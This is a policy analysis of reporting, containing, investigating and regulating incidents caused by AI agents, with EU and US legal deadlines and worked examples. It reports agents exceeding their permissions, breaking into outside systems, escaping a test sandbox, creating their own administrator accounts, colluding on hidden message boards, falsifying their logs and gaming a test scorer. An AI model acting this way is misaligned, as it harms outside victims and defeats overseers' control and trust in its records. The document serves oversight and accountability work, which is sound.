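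The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of hardware and software products in general, probably including agents sold as installable software. The manufacturer must report vulnerabilities that an attacker is exploiting and severe incidents that affect the product's security. If an agent exploits a flaw with no attacker behind it, the manufacturer would probably have to report only if the result was a severe incident. The Digital Omnibus on AI amended three regulations but not the Cyber Resilience Act, so the Act's original reporting date still stood.

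The UK and Singapore rely on general laws, which require organisations to report serious breaches of personal data within 72 hours in the UK and three calendar days in Singapore. China's cybersecurity rules give most network operators four hours to report an incident above a set level of severity.

### One Monday in March 2027

Suppose a developer sells an IT-support agent, built on its own frontier model, which European hospitals install on their computers. The developer also operates in California, New York and Illinois, and has signed the EU's code of practice. On the last weekend of February 2027, the agent disables its own access controls at one hospital and changes the network settings, without being told to do either. Alarms stop reaching the nurses, and a patient is seriously hurt.

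On Monday, March 1, at 09:00, the developer's staff discover the cause and realise that the same agent is running in other hospitals. If this counts as a loss of control that caused bodily injury, and as a severe incident under the Cyber Resilience Act, the developer must make the following reports.

| Due | Report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, March 2, 09:00 | Warning of imminent danger, under the three state laws | A public-safety authority that can act |
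| Tuesday, March 2, 09:00 | Early warning, Cyber Resilience Act | National response team and ENISA |
| Thursday, March 4, 09:00 | RAISE Act report | New York's Department of Financial Services |
| Thursday, March 4, 09:00 | SB 315 report | Illinois' emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Thursday, March 4, 09:00 | Fuller notification, Cyber Resilience Act | National response team and ENISA |
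| Tuesday, March 16, at the latest | First report under Article 55 and the code | AI Office |
| Tuesday, March 16 | SB 53 report | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| About April 4 | Final report, Cyber Resilience Act | National response team and ENISA |
| 60 days after the developer resolves the incident | Final report under the code | AI Office |

By March 16, the developer will have sent seven reports to eight authorities. If the patient dies, the code requires the first report earlier, by March 11. The injury happened in Europe, but New York's law covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, and has no requirement about where the injury occurs.

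If the agent exposed patients' records or made them unavailable, the hospital must itself tell the data-protection authority within 72 hours of learning of this. Nobody has to report under Article 73 yet, because the high-risk rules won't apply for another nine months.

### One form for several authorities

California, New York and Illinois all provide for a report with the same four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The same page could be used for all three reports. The developer could send California its New York report on March 4, although California law allows 12 more days.

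Each state also lets a developer follow a federal reporting rule instead, once the state has designated that rule as equivalent or stricter. New York still requires the developer to send it a copy of each report when reporting to the federal authorities. Illinois accepts only federal rules that also require independent audits, so a federal rule that covers only reporting could replace the California and New York rules but not the Illinois rule.

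The European Commission has proposed a single portal, run by ENISA, for several kinds of report. According to Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), a company could submit information once and have it count towards its duties under several laws. Thomson Reuters (2026) lists the GDPR and laws on critical infrastructure and financial IT security among these laws, but not the AI Act. It says reporting "could remain complex in practice". The Cyber Resilience Act already has a smaller version of this system, in which one submission reaches both the national response team and ENISA.

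The AI Act also limits some duplicate reporting. Under Article 73, a provider of a standalone high-risk system that already has an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law will have to report only violations of fundamental rights. A&O Shearman give the example of a financial company, which reports major IT incidents under the finance rules and would file a separate AI Act report only for something like discriminatory loan decisions. The European Commission asked for more examples of such overlaps when it published its draft guidance on Article 73 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

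A good portal would collect the shared facts once, add the questions that each law requires, and forward the answers to the right authorities. The first notice would have to meet the shortest deadline, with details to follow. But a portal can't determine whether an incident meets a law's definition, which is often the hardest part. It would also attract attackers because it would hold descriptions of unfixed flaws, so each authority should see only the reports meant for it.

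### Three delays

None of these deadlines limits how long a company may take to notice an incident. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) points to at least three time intervals in one of Anthropic's cases, in which a model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Three delays are worth measuring separately: from the event to its detection, from detection to notifying the government, and from detection to notifying the people affected.

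The Anthropic model submitted the tip in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police department in early October. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months, nearly all of which passed before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. A 24-hour reporting deadline would have shortened the delay by a couple of weeks at most. Shortening the rest would require a rule that covers detection, such as one requiring developers to review within a week any test in which an agent could reach the live internet.

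Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering that one of its agents had breached the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. The government was both the authority and the victim, so one early message to the right office would have notified both. A law can help by naming that office and allowing incomplete first reports.

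After Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. The three companies need to be told directly and before the public, so that they can fix the vulnerability and find out what the agent took. A detailed public statement could help other attackers if it came before the repairs.

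Shorter deadlines in the state laws would probably not have changed any of this, because none of the three cases clearly meets those laws' definition of a critical safety incident. A reporting form should include the dates when the event happened, when the company noticed it, and when it told those affected. Regulators could then see whether a company is slow to detect incidents or slow to disclose them. If the form included only one date, a company that rarely checks its logs could look as prompt as one that checks them every day.

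### The White House demand

After Anthropic's disclosures in October 2026, the White House's AI task force demanded that developers report incidents immediately and promptly repair any damage. Hoefer recounts that the task force held its first formal meeting a few days later and asked Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to the government. The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA published their voluntary guidance on control incidents.

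The two efforts only partly overlap. The task force is also interested in jailbreaks, in which a person tricks a model into ignoring its restrictions. The guidance covers only control incidents and near misses, and sets up channels for reporting them to the three agencies.

The demand does not have the force of a statute. On November 30, Fischer and Presta wrote that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts. Six large companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that commits them to controls and audits. The government can still put pressure on developers, since it buys their products and could write disclosure duties into its contracts, but those duties would bind only the developers that sign such contracts.

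State law can make federal guidance binding. The three states may designate a guidance document as well as a law, and a developer that chooses to follow a designated document violates state law if it doesn't comply. But voluntary reporting would hardly be equivalent to a 72-hour duty, so the October guidance would probably need firm deadlines before a state could designate it.

### What a useful report contains

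The four items in the state reports are enough to alert an authority, but not to show whether other customers are in danger. Reports under the EU's code should cover much more: when the incident began and ended, who suffered what harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the company's response, the cause, and any related pattern, including near misses. Still, the AI Office considered OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in insufficient, according to Fischer and Presta.

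The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, warns against reporting deadlines that assume a company has already found the root cause. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that such deadlines produce unreliable reports or place unrealistic burdens on companies. The paper also calls for precise definitions, so that reports of minor events don't bury the important ones.

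The Forum's member companies would have to report, but its warning about root causes is sensible. Current laws already allow for it, since Article 73 permits an incomplete first report and the three states accept amended ones. A short deadline therefore does little harm if the first report needs only the facts that someone can act on. OpenAI's month of silence in Australia shows the risk of waiting for a complete account.

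For the purchasing agent's break-in at the wholesaler's portal, the first notice could be as short as this:

> Our purchasing agent PA-1 logged in to your customer portal on February 26 at 18:10, using a password it found in an old email. It downloaded price lists. We discovered this on March 1 at 09:00 and stopped the agent at 09:20. We have kept its logs but don't yet know whether it copied anything else. Please change the password for account 4471. You can reach our head of IT at any hour on the number below.

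The manufacturer could send the same text to an authority, with a line on why the event is reportable. The full report would come later and add the delegation chain, the versions of the model and its instructions, the agent's permissions, the limit it broke, and the cause. It should also list who else runs the same version, because an authority may need to warn them. Hoefer notes that the federal guidance calls for most of the work behind such a report, including preserving evidence, reconstructing what the agents did and analysing the root cause. A company may write less candidly if a plaintiff can use the report against it.

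### When each company sees only its part

The outage of the wholesaler's website, which three companies' agents caused with repeated price checks, would be hard to report under any of these laws. The manufacturer's log shows at most four attempts to get each price, which looks normal, but retries further down the chain could turn those four into 64 requests. Only the wholesaler knows that the site went down, and it doesn't know whose agents were involved.

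The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 fits multi-agent incidents badly. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the draft assumes one system, one event and a simple causal link between them. They cite Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without explicit coordination. They also cite a 2025 cyberattack in which a state-linked group split the work it gave Claude into tasks that each looked harmless. No single step would clearly have been reportable under the draft.

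They wrote before the EU postponed its high-risk rules, so the Commission has had more time to fix the guidance. Their examples are mixed. One is Russian propaganda that several models repeated, which is a problem of bad source material more than of agents interacting. But their central objection is sound, and the AI Act gives it some support. Article 72 will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor, where relevant, how those systems interact with other AI systems. It would be odd to require a company to look for such problems and then give it a report form with space for only one system.

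Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidance to recognise harm that arises from interactions or builds up over many events. They also want confidential channels for whistleblowers, and ways for users, researchers and civil society to report incidents. The three American state laws already let members of the public report critical safety incidents, but that category does not include an overloaded website.

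For a joint report, the first party to notice the harm, here the wholesaler, could file a short account and receive a case number. The authority would begin with the company behind the last agent, ask who sent that agent, and work back along the delegation chain to the manufacturer. Each company would add its own logs under the same number within, say, five working days. No company would have to explain the whole incident or admit that it caused the harm.

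The logs should go to the authority, not to the other companies, which may be competitors. The Frontier Model Forum had to design legal and technical arrangements to protect its members' intellectual property and comply with competition law before they could exchange safety information. An authority would need enough staff to combine the logs, and it couldn't combine them if the agents had no identifiers or their clocks weren't synchronized. The effort wouldn't be worthwhile for small incidents, so it makes sense to open a joint case only when the harm is serious or several victims report the same pattern.

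### Telling the people affected

Most of the duties in the first table are to report incidents to a government. In an opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) complains that the federal guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance is voluntary, so it couldn't oblige a developer to tell victims anyway.

The three binding state laws require reports to authorities, which may pass them to other parts of government, but none requires the developer to inform the victim. The reports are also exempt from public-records requests. Each state will publish or circulate anonymised summaries, and Illinois' first is due by January 1, 2029. A company harmed by an agent in March 2027 might therefore wait almost two years for an official account, and then be unable to tell for certain which incident was its own.

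EU law requires that some victims be told about an incident. Under the GDPR, organisations must tell people about a breach of their personal data if it puts them at high risk. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to tell affected users of their products about an incident. The agent's developer would have to tell the hospital under that rule, but nobody would have to tell the wholesaler, because it never used the purchasing agent and its price lists contain no personal data. Hugging Face was in a similar position when it disclosed its break-in days before OpenAI revealed whose agents were responsible.

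A simple rule could require a company to tell the owner of an affected system directly, within 24 hours of confirming that its agent had got past a password, made an unauthorised payment, altered someone's data or submitted something false to a public authority. This notice shouldn't wait for the government report, because only the owner can change the passwords or check for other damage. The rule should bind deployers as well as developers, since a manufacturer that deploys a purchasing agent is the first to see what the agent did.

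Early notices will sometimes be wrong, and a small business may panic over a harmless login. This seems manageable if the company states what it doesn't yet know. The police may also need a short delay if someone directed the agent on purpose, which a narrow exception could probably allow. Finding the right person to notify may be harder, as OpenAI's email to a public inbox suggests. Some websites publish a security contact in a standard file called security.txt. If a website doesn't, the company could ask the authority that receives its report to forward the notice.

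## Stopping an agent, investigating and correcting the fault

The manufacturer in the example discovered its purchasing agent's break-in at 09:00 and stopped the agent at 09:20. In those twenty minutes, the agent could have emailed the stolen prices to forty suppliers. A faster stop might have caused different damage, such as a payment with no matching order, and a hasty restart could lead to a second break-in.

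NIST, NSA and CISA cover this stage in three of their ten voluntary practices. They advise developers to collect, retain and analyse evidence, shut down undesired activity, and verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. A glove buyer has to do much the same. The table divides the work into seven steps and shows what a rule could require at each.

| Step | What a rule can require | What an inspector can check |
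|---|---|---|
| Halt the agent and its sub-agents | A stop that works without the agent's cooperation, within a set time | Whether anything still runs after someone stops a test agent that has sub-agents |
| Revoke credentials | Cancelling every credential the agent held, found or created | Whether the old credentials still work |
| Preserve evidence | Copies of logs, memory, instructions and versions before any repair | Whether the copies match fingerprints held outside the company |
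| Reconstruct events | A timeline of the whole delegation chain, with any gaps marked | Whether sample entries agree with the records of banks and other outsiders |
| Find the cause | A written explanation, tested where possible | Whether the fault recurs in a closed environment only when the supposed cause is present |
| Fix it | A responsible person and a deadline for each change | Whether every copy of the agent has the change |
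| Verify and restart | Approval by someone who doesn't depend on the agent's output | Which test results that person saw, and when |

The AI Act will make some of the seven steps binding for high-risk systems once its postponed duties apply. Article 14 requires that people be able to halt a system "in a safe state". Article 26 requires deployers to suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk. After a serious incident, Article 73 requires a provider to tell the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. No law in the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, China or Singapore appears to require all seven steps for an ordinary purchasing agent.

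### Stopping without doing more harm

If someone shuts an agent down after the bank has paid a supplier for gloves but before the agent has updated the ledger, the ledger won't show the payment. When the agent restarts, it may find no record of the order and pay a second time. Shutting down an agent that routes hospital alarms may do more harm than letting it run badly for another ten minutes.

Hasty repairs can also make a fault worse. According to the SEC's order, Knight Capital's staff tried to fix a trading error by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and more orders then triggered the old function.

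IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes between cutting a machine's power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled halt first. A similar choice makes sense for agents. The manufacturer can begin at its gateway, where one setting blocks all payments, emails and logins but leaves the agent's memory intact. It then prevents the agent from starting sub-agents. It ends the agent's processes only after a person or ordinary software has completed or reversed any unfinished transactions. A person or a simpler program takes over any work that can't wait. Blocking the gateway takes seconds and is easy to undo, so staff can do it on suspicion alone.

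Stopping an agent also means stopping every copy and sub-agent. In the Hugging Face case, an alert on July 19 led OpenAI to discover what its agents had done. By July 23, staff had reported that all work on the family of models mainly responsible was shut down, but on July 29 they found another version still in use. A manufacturer has fewer agents to find than OpenAI, but some of its sub-agents may have hired agents at other companies, and it can only ask those companies to stop those agents.

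Someone must also be willing to stop an agent before the facts are clear. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. Responders traced the activity to agents in a cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 19, the decisive alert came at 12:03 UTC, but an agent was still able to create an administrator account at 16:48.

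OpenAI has since reversed the default for its most severe alerts, and now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On July 19, that would have meant a pause by about 12:33 if the alert had reached them immediately. OpenAI is also working on software that ends a test if nobody responds. Pausing by default would suit the glove buyer too, since a half-hour pause would do almost no harm. It works less well for agents that people rely on every minute, unless a replacement is ready.

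Robert Saul, who heads the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers respond to security incidents, recommends that companies settle such questions beforehand by drawing up a decision tree (Saul, 2026). It would show what they can isolate without disrupting production and what they would lose by doing nothing. An inspector could ask for the decision tree and then run an unannounced drill to see whether staff follow it.

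### Revoking credentials and preserving evidence

Revoking the credentials a company gave its agent may not be enough to stop it. On July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created for themselves. A day earlier, agents running on a different model had regained administrator access using key material that previous agents had left behind. A rule should therefore also cover credentials that an agent found or created. Saul advises companies to list their agents' keys, service accounts and delegation tokens before anything goes wrong.

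Repairs can destroy evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt a compromised server in early July, it also wiped the improvised message board its agents had been using to communicate. It had preserved the old server's storage, so the messages may have survived. Preserved files helped on July 20, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among material the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which recognised two of the credentials from its own investigation, and the companies realised they might be investigating the same incident.

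Outside investigators from METR later found several gaps in the evidence, which they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The transcripts had no times for individual actions, and most were missing small pieces. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record by making it look as though they had run a different command. The falsifications METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they show why a second log should be kept where agents can't reach it.

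Containment can also get in the way of an investigation. METR couldn't question the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI had good reason to do so, but a rule on evidence could require developers to keep such a model in a form that investigators can run in a closed environment. A deployer that rents its model has a different problem, since the model provider may replace the version involved within weeks. The manufacturer should therefore ask its suppliers at once to keep that version and suspend routine deletion of their logs. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) suggests that practitioners don't consider this a solved problem. It summarises the report IR 8621, on a workshop in May with more than 400 participants, and lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US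 administration's term for AI.)

### Why the first repair failed

OpenAI had a chance to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. On July 5 it found that agents had taken control of an internal server. It took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they had used and reported it to the software's developer. The tests resumed on July 7. Agents reached the internet again by another route just after midnight on July 8.

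The repair closed one way out but left the agents with the same reasons to look for another. Root-cause analysis is meant to find such reasons by tracing an incident back to the conditions that made it possible and identifying which of them the company can change. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns in the models' behaviour: cheating to get a better score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting one another's goals. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had reinforced it.

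Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The figures don't prove that impossible tasks caused the break-in, because agents also spend longer on very hard tasks that can be solved. In a new evaluation that tested another part of the explanation more directly, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT.

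Another cause was organisational. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using a message board and agents getting onto the internet, and the June 27 responders also found a message board. Yet the leaders of the July 5 response did not know about the board or understand its significance. OpenAI now plans to define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams take part in the response, and who may stop or restart an agent.

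For the purchasing agent, the causes might be an old password in the email archive, a gateway that allowed logins to unfamiliar sites, an instruction to beat last quarter's price, and a model that tries passwords it finds. The manufacturer can correct the first three, but only the model provider can correct the fourth. Until the provider does, the manufacturer should assume that the agent will try again.

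A few uneventful days after a restart prove very little. If a fault occurs in one task in 1,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tasks is

1 − 0.999^n.

After 100 tasks, this is only about 10%, and it takes nearly 3,000 tasks to reach 95%. The manufacturer would learn more by recreating the conditions with a dummy portal and a planted password, then checking whether the agent tries to use the password and whether the gateway blocks it if it does. It could then let the agent collect quotes for a week before allowing it to place small orders. OpenAI now decides on restarts separately for each kind of work, and sets conditions on network access, monitoring and review. If its July restart had required someone to search for other ways out of the sandbox, the tests might have stayed off a little longer. It is uncertain whether the search would have found the route the agents used, because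 that route depended on a flaw nobody knew about.

### Three inquiries into the Hugging Face case

OpenAI investigated itself with help from the security company CrowdStrike, and published a technical report on August 26. It had the fullest access to the evidence and was frank about several missed signals, but it also had an interest in showing that it had solved the problem. For example, OpenAI writes that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But it had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so their success here is weak evidence of how well they would detect a new kind of misbehaviour.

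METR published its findings on the same day. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They answered seven agreed questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they concealed it or worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits and used about $400,000 of them.

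METR found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had used the main message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions online, whereas METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many already had an answer that would have passed, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI describes this mistake too, but the difference between the accounts matters for the remedy, because hiding the solutions better would not have stopped agents that already had them.

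METR acknowledges limits to its work. OpenAI chose the period to examine, supplied the data and could remove any non-public information from the report, although METR states that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was removed. OpenAI first provided only about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR received a much broader set on its third visit and substantially revised its report. It relied heavily on AI agents to read the material. These agents made mistakes, and they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. METR could not rule out that they had misled it. The inquiry did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its internal investigation or its planned repairs.

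The EU's AI Office has legal powers that METR lacked. On August 24, three weeks after it gained powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, it sent model providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent both companies requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the requests concerned security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

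As of December 6, the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg in reporting that formal investigations could begin this month and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales. A request for information is an early step and doesn't mean either company has broken the law.

### Seven recommendations from GovAI

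GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published Zaheed Kara's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* in September 2026. The brief proposes changes to the EU and US state rules. None of its recommendations is law in the form proposed, but the Hugging Face case illustrates each of them.

| Recommendation | In the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI found the compromised internal server six days before the break-in at Hugging Face began |
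| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The agents were taking part in an internal test |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | METR needed OpenAI's consent |
| Make it easier to trace agents to their operators | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | METR had to estimate when individual actions took place |
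| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | METR worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | METR's inquiry did not cover OpenAI's repairs |

The last recommendation may be the easiest to adopt, because OpenAI has already published a list of planned changes. A regulator would only need the power to ask OpenAI, six months later, which changes it had made. The recommendations on independent investigation and safe harbours raise harder questions.

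### Who should investigate

A developer knows its own systems best and has to start investigating immediately. But it also decides which questions to ask, and it may prefer an explanation that requires only a software fix to one that would delay its next model. METR's inquiry shows that outsiders can reach a different conclusion about the same incident within a few weeks. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

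METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies and that it knew its report might discourage other developers from letting investigators in. It says this affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. Any invited investigator would have this difficulty, but a legal right of access would reduce it.

Aviation in the United States has such an investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). It is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration, so it can criticise the regulator as well as airlines. The NTSB can't impose fines or order changes, but the Secretary of Transportation must respond in writing within 90 days to each recommendation it addresses to the department. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) groups frontier AI development with aviation, civilian nuclear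 power and some life-sciences research as "security-critical", and calls for a legally mandated incident regime. The regime would apply after deployment, so a break-in during an internal test might fall outside it.

An AI investigation board faces serious objections. Few people can analyse a thousand agents' transcripts, and most of those who can probably work for the developers. The board would hold secrets that rivals and foreign governments want, and answering its questions could distract engineers who are still containing the incident. METR's visits began on July 29, after most of the emergency work was over, which suggests that a short delay is workable if the company has preserved the evidence. The AI Act offers a partial alternative by letting the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model but, as GovAI notes, the Act's reporting rules do not require an outside investigation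 after an incident.

Such investigations make sense only for serious cases. METR's $400,000 in computing credits alone would be more than six times the wholesaler's loss. An investigation might be warranted when an agent gets past another organisation's security without being instructed to, and either the harm is grave or there are signs that the same fault affects many users. The investigator should be able to choose its own data, run the model, examine the repairs and publish its findings. If the company wants something removed from the report, a third party should decide whether to remove it.

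### Protecting reports without excusing harm

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people or companies from certain penalties if they meet set conditions. GovAI suggests piloting one to encourage candid, early reporting. Even when a report is mandatory, a developer that fears a fine may leave out details that investigators need.

Aviation has offered such protection for about fifty years through NASA's confidential reporting system. Under the FAA's policy, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or a suspended licence, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. The system's two million reports show that people will use a protected channel, though not how many accidents it has prevented.

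AI developers have less reason than pilots to avoid accidents, which weakens the comparison. A crash could kill the pilot who causes it, whereas a developer whose agent breaks into another company suffers much less than the victim and may gain from testing faster than its rivals. If reporting gave the developer full immunity, it could treat break-ins as a normal research expense that somebody else pays. The wholesaler would still have to spend $60,000 on its investigation. Liability also gives companies a reason to prevent incidents, which reporting can't replace.

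American law already encourages candour in accident investigations without preventing lawsuits for damages. A federal statute bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in these lawsuits, but plaintiffs can still use the factual reports of the board's investigators. A trial scheme for AI could follow the same principle. Regulators would waive or reduce fines for an unintentional incident that a company reported promptly, and courts would not admit the report as evidence of fault. The victim could still claim compensation and obtain the logs. Companies would lose the protection if they had acted deliberately, concealed evidence, or failed to fix a fault they had reported before.

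Some lawyers would still advise silence, because a plaintiff could learn what to look for even from a report that courts can't use. Others might use the protection to hide damaging facts, for instance by putting them only in the protected report. The protection should therefore cover the company's own account and analysis, but never the records behind it. A pilot limited to a few years and to large developers would show whether companies report more and whether victims find it harder to recover their losses.

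### How the lessons reach other developers

OpenAI told JFrog, which develops the software on the compromised server, about one flaw on July 6 and reported others later. These reports help every company that uses the software. OpenAI took longer to share the lessons about the agents' behaviour. It gave some details on its blog and at a security conference, and published the full report on August 26, seven weeks after finding the compromised server. Other developers needed these lessons too, since METR notes that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents.

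METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the models' raw reasoning, but to protect trade secrets, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version and had some numbers removed. Security is a better reason for secrecy, at least until the affected companies have repaired the flaws. Litigation may also limit what companies put in writing. OpenAI's outside lawyers hired experts, including CrowdStrike, to assist them. Companies often do this because legal privilege may then keep the experts' work out of court. OpenAI doesn't give this as its reason, and it published a detailed report anyway.

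One remedy is to give different audiences different information. The supplier of faulty software should receive the technical details immediately. An investigator can hold the full evidence in confidence. Other developers mostly need a short warning within days, for example that agents given unsolvable tasks have found ways to communicate across separate tests, and that developers should check their shared services. Such a warning reveals no trade secrets and gives attackers little help.

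The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes this kind of continuous exchange, which serves collective learning, from formal reports to a government. Its members can warn one another, but companies outside the Forum may not receive the warnings. A public authority could warn everyone, including companies that build agents on other developers' models.

NIST lists information sharing and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users among the tasks remaining after its workshop. It also plans to update its general guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents. According to an abstract of Saul's talk (NIST, 2026), every phase of those guidelines needs rethinking for attacks on a model or an autonomous agent. The manufacturer won't read a long technical report about a test at OpenAI, so it needs its system provider to tell it whether its purchasing agent has the same fault and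 which setting to change.

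## Fitting agent rules into product-safety and liability law

Product-safety law already requires companies that sell cars, toasters or pacemakers to look for faults in products they have sold, warn the owners and fix the problem. The glove manufacturer wants the same from its system provider. Product-liability law compensates people hurt by faulty products. Together, these laws could provide many of the rules needed for agents, but both largely treat a product as finished when somebody buys it.

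### The product-safety cycle

Before selling a product, a company assesses how it could hurt someone, including through foreseeable misuse. The company removes the dangers it can, warns about the rest and documents how the product meets legal requirements. For riskier products, an independent body checks the result. After the sale, the company collects complaints and accident reports, a practice regulators call post-market monitoring. If these reports and complaints reveal a danger, the company must take corrective action, such as repairing the product, withdrawing it from shops or recalling it from customers. An injured person can claim compensation by showing that the product was defective, usually without having to show that anyone was careless.

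*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) traces the AI Act's basic concepts, such as "placing on the market", to this older product law. The table shows where duties for running agents would fit.

| Deployment-time duty | Closest counterpart in product law | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Limit what the agent may do without approval | Safe design and instructions | Partial, because deployers change permissions after the sale |
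| Identify the running agent | Serial number and maker's name | Partial, because these don't show whom the agent acts for |
| Log actions | Technical documentation, crash recorders in cars | Partial, because most products record nothing |
| Monitor the agent | Post-market monitoring | Good, though deployers hold much of the data |
| Report incidents | Accident reports | Good for injuries, poor for break-ins |
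| Stop and repair the agent | Corrective action and recall | Good |
| Compensate outsiders | Liability for defects | Good for injured people, poor for companies |
| Limit sub-agents' authority, budget and lifetime | None | None |

The last row is empty because product law assumes that a company chooses a product's parts before selling it. But a parent agent can pick a sub-agent months after the sale, from a company the parent's supplier has never heard of. No product-safety rule limits that sub-agent to its parent's authority or makes it stop when the parent stops.

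Article 25 of the AI Act comes closest. In the amended version that the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with each company whose AI system, tool or service it uses. The agreement specifies what information, technical access and help the provider will get. This works if developers choose the sub-agent in advance, but an agent that finds one while it runs can't wait for two companies to negotiate an agreement. The article may therefore, in effect, require high-risk agents to use only sub-agents from an approved list.

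Technical standards don't fill the gap either. A company that follows official European standards is presumed to comply with the Act, but Nannini and colleagues found that the January 2026 drafts left out three things that distinguish agents: delegation to other agents, memory that builds up over many sessions, and tools that an agent discovers while running.

### What the EU instruments require

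The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess risks before sale, monitor each system throughout its life under a written plan, and correct, disable, withdraw or recall any system that breaks the rules. It does not provide for compensation. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The Commission must publish a template for the monitoring plan by September 2, 2027, three months before the first companies must comply.

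Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* treats the monitoring and reporting articles as having applied to AI in some regulated products since August 2, 2026. The amendments left the start date of those articles unchanged but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so this reading changes little in practice.

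A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is exempt from most of them unless its design later changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. This gives companies a reason to launch early and change little. An agent whose supplier replaces the model every few months will probably lose this exemption before long.

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation has applied since December 13, 2024 and requires all consumer products to be safe. When assessing safety, a company has to consider how connected products might affect its own and whether its product learns. It must report accidents that seriously harm someone and, in a recall, normally offer at least two of three remedies: repair, replacement or refund. These rules would suit agents well, but Nannini and colleagues conclude that the regulation probably doesn't cover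 pure software. EU legislators negotiated it at about the same time as the new Product Liability Directive, but included software only in the directive's definition of a product. The regulation therefore covers a heating agent built into a thermostat but might not cover the same agent sold as an app.

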